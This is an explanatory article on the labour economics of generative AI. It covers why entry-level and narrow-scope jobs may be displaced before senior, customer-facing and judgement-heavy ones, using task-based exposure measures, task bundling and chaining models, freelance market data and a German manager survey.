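# Why AI may displace junior and narrow-scope jobs before senior, customer-facing and judgement-heavy ones

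## What does it mean for a job to be exposed to AI?

Generative AI systems, which produce text, computer code and images on request, can now do part of the work in many office jobs. Many economists and AI developers expect firms to cut back first on beginners and on people whose work consists of a few well-specified tasks, and later, if at all, on experienced staff, people who deal with customers and people who answer for decisions. Economists call a job exposed to AI to the extent that AI could do its tasks or speed them up, or that people already use AI for them. Exposure is therefore a share of tasks, not the probability of losing the job.

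The best-known version of the expectation comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In a May 2025 interview reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The article also cited Aneesh Raman, a LinkedIn executive, as saying that junior software developers, junior paralegals, first-year law associates and young retail staff were already losing ground. The retail staff fit the wider expectation badly, since they deal with customers all day.

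Amodei has reworded the forecast several times without withdrawing it. In a January 2026 essay, excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI "will disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years. "Will" is firmer than "could", but a disrupted job may still exist. By May he sounded more hopeful, arguing that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, and that part grows to fill their day. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, noted his caveat that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that an economy under that much strain may not adjust smoothly. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" and gave neither the 50% figure nor a date.

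Amodei's company, Anthropic, plans for a range of outcomes. Its companion announcement, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, covers unemployment of roughly 5%, roughly 10% and an unprecedented level, and the company admits there that it cannot say how much displacement to expect. Jassem (2026) reported on these three levels of disruption in September, in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*. The headline figure of one in five jobs within four years came from Anthropic's scenarios, not from a new forecast by Amodei.

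The window he gave in 2025 runs until May 2030, so it is too early to judge the forecast. The earliest date in that window has passed without the predicted spike in unemployment. The US rate was 4.2% in June 2026, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate, compared with other workers. McCrory did find weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs.

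### A job as a set of tasks

Describing a job as "exposed" to AI relies on viewing work as a set of tasks. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) start from the idea that making anything requires many separate tasks, each done by some kind of worker or machine. Making a smartphone, for example, includes design, chip manufacture, assembly, quality control, inventory management and marketing. Craft workers, low-skill workers or robots could do the assembly. Which of them does it depends on the state of technology and on who has the advantage at that task relative to the others.

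David Autor and colleagues used this approach in 2003 to explain how computers had affected wages. Computers took over routine clerical and manual tasks because people could write those tasks down as step-by-step instructions. This replaced some workers, but computers made those who solved unusual problems or handled complex communication more productive.

Technology can automate a task, taking it away from workers. It can also make workers better at a task they keep, as a better drill does for drilling, or create new tasks for people, as computer-assisted design did. Using data on 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that a group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation saw its wages fall by 12% relative to other groups, and its hours worked per person by 8.2%. A group that gained 10% in new tasks saw relative wages rise by 8.5% and hours by 26%.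 These figures describe robots and older software, so they don't forecast the effects of generative AI, but they do show that counting only lost tasks leaves out the gains from new ones.

### Two ways to measure exposure

One approach rates tasks in advance. Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock did this in *GPTs are GPTs*, which appeared in *Science* in 2024. They took task descriptions from O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations, and had both people and the language model GPT-4 rate them. A task counted as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for it without loss of quality. Their most widely used score, which they labelled β (beta), gives full weight to tasks where the model alone achieves this and half weight to tasks where it would need additional software:

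β = share exposed to the model alone + ½ × share exposed with added software

In a hypothetical occupation with twenty equally important tasks, if a model alone halves the time for six tasks and a model with extra software halves it for another eight, then β is 6/20 + ½ × 8/20, or 50%. The calculation doesn't depend on whether any firm has bought the software or whether the worker stays involved.

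The other approach measures what people already use AI for. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks and reports each task's share of usage. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of US payrolls, uses both measures and describes how the index has changed. The March 2025 release covered only Anthropic's consumer application. Later releases added usage through the interface that lets other companies' software call Claude directly, which probably includes much of the work that runs without a person typing.

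Each measure partly fills the other's gaps. Ratings cover tasks nobody has tried using AI for yet, but they rely on guesses about what a model can do, and models have improved a lot since the raters made them. Usage records don't rely on such guesses, but they come from one company's customers and show shares of conversations rather than working hours. It's also hard to tell whether a request to fix code came from a professional programmer or a student.

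Both measures average task scores into one number per occupation, a limitation that matters more for the question of who is displaced first. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that two occupations can have the same average even if exposure is concentrated in a few tasks in one and spread across everything the worker does in the other. The average also ignores differences between people in the same occupation. A software developer aged 23 and one aged 50 get the same score, even if the first fixes small bugs all day and the second mostly decides what to build. A high score for software development therefore does not by itself show that the 23-year-old is in more danger. Showing that would also require an argument about how firms divide tasks between the two, or about what each of them knows.

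### Automating and complementary use

The Anthropic index also sorts usage by type. In automating use, AI does a task in place of a worker, such as writing a report. In complementary use, the worker still does the task, and AI explains, checks or helps to improve a draft. (Anthropic calls this "augmentative" use, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues dropped the word because "labour-augmenting" has a different technical meaning in growth economics.) In May 2025, according to Axios, complementary use was still more common. Amodei expected automating use to overtake it within a couple of years or less.

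Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a tool can hurt workers even when it complements their work rather than automating it. Suppose a better drill doubles the number of holes a worker can make in an hour. If customers want hardly any more holes than before, the firm needs fewer hours of drilling, and the drillers' real wages can fall.

Automating one task can also raise the value of the tasks around it, which Gans calls the focus mechanism. For example, a lawyer who no longer reviews documents has more time for strategy, does it better, and may be worth more to clients. Across the whole occupation, this looks like complementary use, even though it began with the automation of a task.

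Law firms also show that AI's effect depends on whose job it is. In many firms, first-year associates review the documents rather than partners. When AI does the review, the partner becomes more productive, but the associate loses the work that filled the week. Lichtenberg uses this split to show how a growing market can still leave beginners worse off. Neither exposure measure captures the difference, because both treat "lawyer" as one occupation.

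### From exposure to employment

AI can automate most of a job without reducing the number of people who hold it, most simply because demand for the work may grow. If AI takes over 90% of the hours in a job, firms need only a tenth of the workers to produce the same amount, so customers would have to buy ten times as much to keep all of them employed. In most cases demand will grow, but by less than that, and cheaper legal advice may attract many more new buyers than cheaper payroll processing.

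Firms also change which tasks a job includes. Gans gives the example of a radiologist who classifies images and consults with physicians, while a separate technical employee handles quality assurance. Once AI reads the images, the hospital could combine consultation with oversight of the AI in one broad role. It could equally have a senior clinician only consult and hire a specialist to monitor the model. These outcomes reward different people, and a study that holds the old job description fixed would miss both.

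Gans, drawing on work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, argues that the tasks left after automation may be harder or easier than the ones removed. If software does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk is left with exceptions, problem-solving and conversations with clients. Fewer people qualify for that work, so wages may rise while employment falls. If software instead does the most demanding part of a job, more people can do the rest, and employment may rise while wages fall. The first case hurts beginners even if the occupation as a whole benefits, because the automated tasks are the ones beginners could have done.

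Finally, a firm can shrink without dismissing anyone. Axios described a sequence in which companies first stop opening new posts, then stop refilling the ones people leave, and only then replace existing staff. Imagine a firm with 100 analysts, 15% of whom leave each year. If it stops hiring, it has about 72 after two years, all with at least two years' experience, so the whole adjustment has fallen on beginners. This would happen even if AI were no better at a beginner's tasks than at anyone else's, because not hiring is cheaper and less painful than firing. Layoff announcements are therefore a poor measure of the effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the employment gap for young Americans in exposed jobs came mainly from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving.

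### Seniority, scope, responsibility and customer contact

The expectation that AI will displace junior jobs first combines four properties of a job. Seniority is how much experience the holder has. Scope is the range of tasks and how far someone else has specified them in advance. Responsibility is whether the holder answers for decisions, and customer contact is how much of the work happens with the people it is for. These properties are often correlated, since firms tend to give new people small, well-defined tasks away from clients, but not always. The table describes five jobs by these properties as employers commonly arrange them, though individual posts differ.

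| Job | Seniority | Scope | Responsibility | Customer contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year law associate on document review | Junior | Narrow | Low; a partner answers for the result | Little |
| Call-centre support agent | Often junior | Narrow | Low; scripts and supervisors settle most cases | Constant |
| Radiologist who reads only screening mammograms | Senior | Narrow | High; signs off each reading | Almost none |
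| Newly qualified primary school teacher | Junior | Broad | High within the classroom | Constant, with pupils and parents |
| Law firm partner | Senior | Broad | High | Frequent |

The prediction is clear only for the associate and the partner, because in each case all four properties point the same way. The radiologist is safer than the teacher if experience protects people, but less safe if broad scope does. The support agent has only customer contact, so call centres are a good place to find out how much customer contact protects a job.

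Most of the statistics cannot separate these explanations. For example, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare workers aged 22 to 25 with older workers in the same data. Age is a reasonable stand-in for experience, but a 24-year-old is also more likely to have a narrow job and little responsibility, so any of these three differences could explain a gap between age groups.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

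Seniority might still matter in its own right, because two people with identical tasks can bring different knowledge to them. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, and people who have it often struggle to put it into words. A new accounting graduate knows from textbooks when a company may book a sale as revenue. An auditor with twenty years' experience has also learned from practice which of a finance director's explanations to question further.

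Language models learn largely from written text, so one would expect them to be strong in codified knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer this as one possible reason why AI might hit entry-level workers hardest. Formal education consists mainly of codified knowledge, which is most of what a graduate can offer an employer. AI would then replace what beginners know while making the tacit knowledge of their seniors more useful. Consistent with this idea, their payroll data show that employment of young workers fell in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right because occupations differ in many other ways.

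The distinction also tracks age less closely than the accounting example implies. A tax specialist may have spent decades mastering rules that are all in print, while a first-year nurse has already learned things on the ward that no manual contains. If AI replaces codified knowledge, the specialist's long experience protects her only to the extent that it taught her more than the rules.

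## Why is a job made of a few separable tasks easier to automate?

The tax specialist's employer can replace her knowledge of the rules only if it can separate that part of the work from the rest of her job. Sometimes this is easy. A law firm can send a folder of documents to an AI system and get back a list of the relevant ones, without changing anyone else's work much. A primary school would find it harder to have AI explain fractions and leave the teacher to notice which pupils are lost.

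Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model this difference in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*. They argue that employers pay for jobs rather than tasks, so AI's effect on an occupation depends both on whether AI can do a task and on how much it costs to separate that task from the rest of the job. They call a job a weak bundle if its tasks are cheap to separate and a strong bundle if they aren't.

In the model, a job consists of two tasks, and a firm can use AI for one of them in two ways. It can give the worker an AI assistant and have the worker keep doing both tasks, or it can let AI do that task on its own and pay a person only for the other. In a weak bundle, the firm chooses autonomous AI and the job gets narrower. Employment then falls if lower prices bring in little extra business. In a strong bundle, the firm chooses the assistant, and the worker keeps the whole job and a larger share of what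 customers pay.

### A claims office with cheap and costly handovers

Suppose an insurer pays a claims handler $30 an hour for a 40-hour week. The handler spends half the week on standard letters and half on disputed claims. An AI system could write all the letters for $100 a week, which would save $500. Alternatively, the handler could draft the letters with AI and finish them personally, which would cut the time spent on them from 20 hours to 12 and save $200 after paying $40 for the software.

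Splitting the job looks better by $300, but that figure leaves out the time the handler spends catching up. Each week the machine passes on 60 claims, and the handler has to find out what has already happened on each one before dealing with the dispute.

| Weekly figures per handler | Handover takes 5 minutes | Handover takes 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from splitting, before handovers | $500 | $500 |
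| Cost of 60 handovers | $150 | $600 |
| Net result of splitting | $350 saved | $100 lost |
| Net result of an AI assistant | $200 saved | $200 saved |
| The insurer's choice | Split the job | Keep the job whole |

The two columns differ only in how much effort coordination takes. The AI is equally good at letters in both, and both would get the same exposure score.

If the number of claims stays the same, some handlers lose their jobs even when a strong bundle keeps the job whole. Work that took ten handlers takes eight with the assistant and a little over six after the split. Keeping all ten would require more claims.

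### What holds a bundle together

Garicano's *The task is not the job*, a less technical account of the same theory published in Silicon Continent, describes three traits that make tasks costly to separate. One is unpredictable demand. A firm can assign easy cases to AI and hard ones to people only if it can tell them apart in advance, but a seemingly routine call about a software bug may involve a much worse problem with the customer's account. Yanhui Wu, one of Garicano's co-authors, spent time at a Chinese customer service firm that had used a specialised AI model for two years and still needed human agents. A senior manager there said that separating the delicate work from the routine would mean constant switching between AI and people, and that "the coordination cost would be too high."

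Tasks also belong together if doing one makes a person better at another. A radiologist who has talked to the patient and read the clinical record interprets the scan better than one who sees only the image. Finally, tasks belong together if nobody can tell how much each input contributed to a joint result, which matters most when someone has to be liable for it.

Garicano's list includes unpredictable demand, but Princeton's summary of the theory has the need to synchronise actions instead, so the list may not be final. The summary also uses radiology as its example of a strong bundle. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists, yet radiology is now among the best-paid specialties and is hiring at record levels. Besides reading scans, radiologists consult surgeons and decide hard cases. The theory suggests that a radiologist who only reads screening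 mammograms is much less protected, however senior, because that job bundles few other tasks with the reading.

The strength of a bundle can change. In the claims office, an AI system that wrote the handler a good summary of each case might cut a 20-minute handover to five minutes, and the insurer would then split a job that it had kept whole. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a formal model, where AI that automates nothing can still lead firms to redraw jobs by reducing the context lost between workers. When AI does take over a task, standardised interfaces favour splitting the job, but the job may become wider if running the machine requires the job holder's own context.

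### What workers do with the freed time

Garicano and his colleagues study what it costs to remove a task from a job, while Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study what happens to the tasks that remain. An O-ring is the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after it in 1993 because in many kinds of work one bad component ruins the whole product, just as one mistake in a recipe may make a dinner inedible.

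To capture this, the model multiplies the qualities of a job's tasks instead of adding them. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, takes readers through the steps. A worker has h hours to divide among n tasks, and each hour spent on a task adds a units of quality to it. Dividing the time evenly gives:

output before automation = (a × h/n)^n

If machines then do k of the tasks at quality θ (theta), the worker divides the same hours among fewer tasks:

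output after automation = θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a worker spends ten hours a week on each of four tasks, which produces a quality of 1 on each, and a machine can do any of the tasks at a lower quality of 0.8.

| Tasks automated | Worker's hours per remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 1.33 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 2.56 |
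| 3 | 40 | 4 | 2.05 |
| 4 | None left | None left | 0.41 |

Automating one of the four tasks nearly doubles output, even though the machine is worse at it than the worker, because the worker then does the other three better. With three tasks automated, output is still twice its original level and would fall by four-fifths without the worker, even though a simple count of tasks would suggest that the worker is three-quarters redundant. Gans and Goldfarb therefore say that indices that add up exposed tasks overstate displacement when the tasks depend on one another.

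These gains are probably too large for most real jobs. In the model, doubling the hours spent on a task doubles its quality, but a fourth hour spent on a letter rarely improves it as much as the first. If quality rises only with the square root of the hours, automating the first task increases output by 23% instead of 90%. The direction of the effect stays the same as long as extra attention helps.

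A field experiment with supermarket cashiers gives some support to the idea that people put more effort into their remaining tasks when a machine takes one away. Cashiers normally scan the shopping and collect the payment, and *Automation Enables Specialization* reports that when they scanned faster, they took longer over payment. The experiment rotated them between this usual job and a redesigned one. However, cashiers' tasks are short and repetitive, so the results are weak evidence about jobs like a lawyer's.

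AI may also affect two people in the same occupation differently. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, by Freund and Mann, models workers as having a different level of skill at each task. When AI takes over one task, a worker's skills at the remaining tasks matter more, so the effect on their wage depends on all their skills. If AI drafts contracts, a lawyer who was mediocre at drafting but good with clients gains relative to a colleague with the opposite strengths.

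Higher output per worker adds jobs only if demand grows enough. According to Imas, it does if a 10% price cut increases sales by more than 10%.

### The last task

In this example, the worker is still very valuable with one task left, but that protection ends if the firm automates the last task too, because it then saves the entire wage. Imas argues that this gives firms a much stronger reason to invest in automating jobs with few tasks. Suppose automating any task costs $10 million. Spending that on the only task left in a job removes the whole wage bill, whereas the firm would still need the worker if the job had 19 other tasks that only people can do.

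Gans and Goldfarb find that a firm may automate nothing for years and then adopt several tools at once, even if the technology has improved smoothly, because automating one task in a job changes the return to automating the next. A worker in such a job could therefore see rising pay and productivity until shortly before the job disappears.

Imas's candidates for displacement are truck drivers rather than junior office workers. Roughly three million Americans drive trucks, many of them in their 50s. Long-haul drivers do little besides move the truck safely from one place to another, since other people handle the loading and logistics. Companies such as Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run driverless trucks on limited routes. A management consultant does research, data analysis, slides, client meetings and other work, so AI would have to take over far more before the firm could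 do without one. By this reasoning, a 24-year-old consultant is safer than a 55-year-old truck driver, even though the consultant has a higher exposure score.

The reasoning depends on how finely we divide a job into tasks. O*NET lists about 20 tasks for the average occupation, but "driving" could count as one task or a dozen. The number of tasks a firm could automate separately matters more than the number in a catalogue. A young consultant who spends every week on slides also has a narrower job than the occupation's description suggests.

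### Why the order of the tasks matters

People do most tasks in some order, and the position of a task can decide whether a firm gives it to AI. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, use the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI only drafts the report, the data scientist has to check the draft. If AI also fetches the data and does the analysis, there is still only one draft to check. Demirer and colleagues call such a run of steps a chain. Chains save checking time, but a mistake at any step spoils the result and the AI has to start again:

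expected cost of a chain = time to prompt AI and check the final step ÷ probability that every step succeeds

One of their examples, with illustrative times, has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that suit it badly. Each suitable step takes a person 8 minutes by hand. AI gets such a step right 70% of the time, and each attempt takes 6 minutes to prompt and check. Using AI for one step therefore takes 6/0.7, or 8.6, minutes on average, which is slower than doing it by hand. But if the two suitable steps are consecutive, AI can do them as a chain, with a single 6-minute round of prompting and checking per attempt. It gets both right 49% of the time, so the chain takes 6/0.49, or 12.2, minutes on average, against 16 by hand. If the suitable and unsuitable steps alternate, no chain is worthwhile and the firm uses no AI.

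AI may also take over a step that people do better if it does the neighbouring steps well. In another example, AI succeeds at the middle of three steps only 30% of the time. A person does that step in 6 minutes, while using AI for it alone would take nearly 12 minutes of someone's time. However, AI is 95% reliable at the long step before it and 90% reliable at the step after it. Giving all three steps to AI takes 15.6 minutes of human time, compared with 35.4 minutes when each step is assigned separately to whichever option takes less time. The calculation assumes that checking the end result takes no longer when AI has done more of the work, which seems optimistic for a report based on faulty data.

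Demirer and colleagues tested these ideas by combining O*NET tasks with records of what people use Claude for. Steps done with AI tended to be next to each other, although the average run of such steps was only 1.45 steps long. In their stricter comparisons of similar tasks across occupations, a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if a neighbouring task did.

The evidence that scattered exposure protects work is mixed. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so a language model had to guess it for 872 occupations. Occupations with more scattered exposure did not clearly use AI less. Demirer and colleagues had reported such an effect for occupations in a February version of their paper, but they no longer detect it in the October version. The effect did appear in 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management, for which practitioners had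 documented the real order. Among these groups, a one-standard-deviation increase in scatter went with a fall of about a third of a standard deviation in the share of steps done with AI. Only 4% of those steps counted as done with AI, after a rough matching to O*NET, and none of these comparisons establishes cause. The business-process result is worth taking seriously because the order of steps was better recorded, but it covers a narrower range of work.

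The February version also compared lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can have AI prepare the background research, slides and examples in one block before class, while a tutor needs them at unpredictable moments between a student's questions. The two jobs may have the same share of exposed tasks, but the lecturer's are easier to hand over to AI.

A job is safest when few of its tasks are exposed to automation and those few are scattered among the others. Many beginners have jobs made up mostly of exposed tasks that sit next to each other. Suppose a firm has a senior data scientist define the question and present the findings, and a junior analyst do the three steps in between. A single chain of automated steps can then cover everything the analyst does, and the senior can check the report. In Gans's model of task bundling, too, protecting a bundle can preserve the top job while eliminating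 the less expert role that used to do the automated task. Junior employees are at risk here because of how the firm has divided the work, not because of their age or ability.

### Fewer clerks on better pay

Losing tasks can also change who is qualified for a job. Autor and Thompson argue in *Expertise* that when automation takes the easier part of a job, pay rises and employment falls, and that the reverse happens when it takes the harder part.

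Their main example compares two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications, and kept the counting and shelving. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of US bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

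The pattern extends beyond these two occupations. Autor and Thompson compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations, and rated the expertise each task required by how rare and specialised its vocabulary was. Occupations that lost their less expert tasks tended to rise in pay and shrink in numbers, while those that lost expert tasks tended to fall in pay and grow in numbers. Separately, occupations that lost more tasks than they gained also tended to shrink. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because productivity grew faster than demand for their work. Either way, a beginner in 2018 faced a third fewer accounting clerk posts, and harder work in those that remained.

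Online booking similarly took over searching for flights, comparing hotels and issuing tickets from travel agents. US travel agent employment is more than 60% below its dot-com-era peak, according to figures from Ernie Tedeschi of Stripe Economics that Garicano cites. Many of the agents who stayed moved to expensive, personalised trips and charged planning fees. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Some of that rise may reflect the worst-paid agents leaving, which would raise the average even if nobody's pay increased.

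Accountants look better protected than bookkeeping clerks. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of accountants and auditors will grow 5% by 2034, while employment of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks will fall 6%. Garicano attributes the difference to bundling: clerks record transactions and reconcile ledgers, while accountants apply tax law to a particular client and sign audits. The United States now has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, with median pay of $81,680, although Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the occupation's probability of automation at 94% in 2013.

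The two projections are forecasts, so they can't confirm the theory. All these cases also carry some risk of circular reasoning, because it's easy to call a bundle strong once the job has survived. A fairer test would rate the bundles first and look at employment afterwards.

"Accountant" also covers very different jobs. Silicon Continent describes most accounting tasks as the diligent completion of spreadsheets. A partner who signs audits has a strong bundle of tasks, but a trainee who fills in the spreadsheets may have one nearly as weak as the clerk's. Garicano rejects Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs but accepts that the disruption to junior career ladders is real.

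### Freelancers who sell one task at a time

Online freelancing is a useful test because clients can buy a single task, such as a blog post, without hiring anyone for the rest of a job. Freelancers should therefore get little protection from having their tasks bundled together. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Hui, Reshef and Zhou that employment and earnings fell among freelancers in the categories more exposed to generative AI.

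Chin and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compared how people use ChatGPT with the jobs clients post on Upwork. Content writing made up 14.5% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations but only about 1.3% of Upwork posts. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. Posts for video and animation, which people attempt less often in ChatGPT, grew by about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace.

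Of 63 categories of work, 43 fit this pattern, with either a high share of ChatGPT use and a falling share of Upwork posts, or a low share of use and a rising share of posts. By chance alone, about half would fit. Web development, which had the largest recent fall, is an exception. Its share of posts fell by two percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, although it accounted for under 0.5% of ChatGPT conversations. Programmers may use AI through other tools, which a sample of ChatGPT conversations would miss.

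The surviving work also seems somewhat broader, at least where clients want AI involved. Posts that asked for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI output, contained 3.35 distinct tasks on average, against 3.19 in other posts, a difference of only about one task in every six posts. The combinations of tasks differed more. In AI-related posts, 8.4% of task pairs had rarely appeared together before generative AI, compared with 2.4% in other posts. For instance, a client might want AI-generated video along with editing and motion graphics.

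Fixed-price budgets for AI-related posts were 52% higher than for other posts in the same category and month. Hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers hired by the hour worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. So clients were buying larger projects rather than paying much more per hour. Clients who ask for AI skills may have had more ambitious plans anyway, so this doesn't show that AI made the projects larger. OpenAI and Upwork also both benefit from the view that AI broadens freelance work.

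Chin and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yiu and co-authors in which the more exposed freelancers left their old fields and bid for higher-value contracts. Those whose skills were specific to one field found this harder. When clients stop paying for blog posts, a writer who can also edit video can bid for editing work, but being better at writing blog posts may not help.

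## Do judgement and responsibility for decisions protect a job?

A writer who can no longer sell blog posts could look for work that involves more decisions, such as choosing what a company's advertising should promise. People give two reasons why AI might threaten this kind of work less. One is that AI is worse than people at judgement, which means deciding what to do when nobody has fully specified the goal, the context or the consequences of a mistake. The other is that a person has to be responsible for the decision, even if AI makes it well.

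Better models would undermine the claim that AI lacks the judgement these jobs need, but a person would still have to be responsible for decisions because of laws, contracts and what clients and colleagues will accept.

### Prediction and judgement

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) separate judgement from prediction in *Artificial Intelligence*. Prediction in their sense means using available data to fill in missing information, such as whether a lump is cancerous. Judgement means working out how good or bad each possible outcome would be. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2019), they add that this takes effort, because someone has to think through every situation that might arise.

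Suppose an AI system estimates a 10% chance that a lump is cancerous. A doctor who thinks missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as doing a needless biopsy should do the biopsy whenever the risk is above about 5%, so this patient gets one. A doctor who thinks it is only five times as bad should wait until the risk reaches about 17%. The AI's estimate doesn't determine which ratio is right.

When machines make prediction easier, human judgement becomes more valuable, as long as a person still decides. Agrawal and colleagues describe a pen-like camera that tells a brain surgeon, with over 90% accuracy, whether a piece of tissue contains cancer cells. The surgeon then makes a better choice about what to remove. But if someone can write down in advance what to do for every possible prediction, a machine can take over the decision too. Once a hospital has agreed on the 20-to-1 ratio, software can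 apply the 5% threshold to every patient, so a few doctors exercise their judgement once on behalf of all the others. Developers can also get machines to copy judgement that nobody has written down, as they did with self-driving cars by recording how people drove over millions of kilometres.

Whether judgement protects a job also depends on who makes the decision. O*NET lists answering routine correspondence as a task in nine occupations. When an email program suggests replies, a loan clerk still chooses what to send. But an executive assistant typically drafts replies for a boss who makes that choice, so the software replaces the assistant's whole contribution to the task. In many junior jobs, too, someone else makes the decision.

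In a later model, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, distinguish two kinds of judgement. Payoff judgement is knowing which action to take in a given situation. Opportunity judgement is noticing that something could be started or improved. A worker in the model keeps improving a piece of work until they fail to spot another opportunity. If γ (gamma) is the chance of spotting one in each round and M is the net value of each improvement, then:

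expected value of the work = γ × M/(1 − γ)

Someone with a γ of 0.5 makes one improvement on average, and someone with a γ of 0.9 makes nine. If an AI tool raises the value of each improvement from $100 to $200, the first person's work gains $100 and the second person's gains $900. Opportunity judgement therefore always becomes more valuable with a better tool. Payoff judgement usually does too, unless the tool leads people to put in much less effort. Skill at carrying out the work loses value in either case.

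Judgement does not have to come with age. Experienced people may spot more opportunities because they have seen more things go wrong, but a 24-year-old who keeps noticing what customers dislike about a product also has plenty of opportunity judgement. In the model, generative AI can also supply some of both kinds of judgement. How well it does so has to be measured, and the answer changes as AI improves.

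### Which tasks managers would give to AI

Managers seem to treat judgement as a reason to hire a person. Rost and Stephany (*Will AI Replace Juniors?*, 2026) tested this in a survey experiment with managers of 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy, which includes IT companies, media agencies and tax consultants. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

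Each manager imagined that the firm would need more capacity in the long term for work that beginners usually do. About half of the managers, chosen at random, received a questionnaire describing standardised, clearly structured tasks, such as data maintenance, simple research and recurring customer enquiries. The rest received one describing tasks that required professional judgement, contextual knowledge and independent problem-solving, such as preparing individual recommendations or handling more complex enquiries.

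The managers then rated how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average for standardised tasks was 3.2, and complexity lowered it by 0.54 points. They also rated how important it was for a person to review the AI's output. Complexity raised that rating by only 0.15 points, since it was already 4.3 out of 5 for standardised tasks.

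Both descriptions concerned beginners' work, so the difference came from the tasks, not from seniority. This supports the idea that narrow, well-specified work is what puts beginners at risk. However, Rost and Stephany did not ask about experienced people doing standardised work, so the experiment can't show whether seniority itself protects workers. It also can't separate the effect of judgement from that of contextual knowledge or problem-solving, because the complex version included all three.

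The protection also looks modest. The average for complex tasks, about 2.7, is close to the middle of the scale, so many managers had not ruled out AI even for those. Managers who personally used AI at least several times a week were more willing to use it instead of a beginner, by 0.39 points, than those who used it less. This is a correlation, but if using AI does make managers more willing, wider use could offset much of the effect of complexity.

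Before describing the tasks, the survey asked how the availability of AI would affect the firm's hiring over the next two years. These are the answers from firms that had any need for each group:

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Beginners | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Rost and Stephany predicted that managers would expect to increase hiring of experienced staff, who would direct and check the AI. But more managers expected hiring to fall than to rise, for both experienced staff and beginners, and the gap was wider for beginners.

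The difference between beginners and experienced staff nearly disappeared among firms that had falling revenue and expected it to keep falling. Of these firms, 41.9% expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners and 41.0% expected it to reduce their hiring of experienced staff. Perhaps firms under pressure look for savings at every level. Their managers may also be attributing to AI some cuts they would have made anyway.

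All these answers are intentions, and the scenario did not mention wages, the price of the software or the quality of the applicants, any of which could change a real decision. The hiring question also counted firms rather than jobs, so a few firms that expand a lot could outweigh many that hire slightly fewer people. The managers answered between June and August 2026, with whatever AI tools they knew in mind.

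### Who answers for the decision?

The managers wanted a person to check AI's work even on data maintenance and simple research. They may have doubted its accuracy, but a firm could also want a person to check the work because someone has to take the blame for mistakes.

Garicano argues in Silicon Continent that judgement and responsibility for decisions do protect a job, using the example of a building site. The contract requires the builders to finish in March but doesn't specify who goes first when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day, so the site manager decides. Economists call this power to settle whatever the contract and the firm's procedures left open "residual decision rights", a term Garicano takes from Oliver Hart and John Moore.

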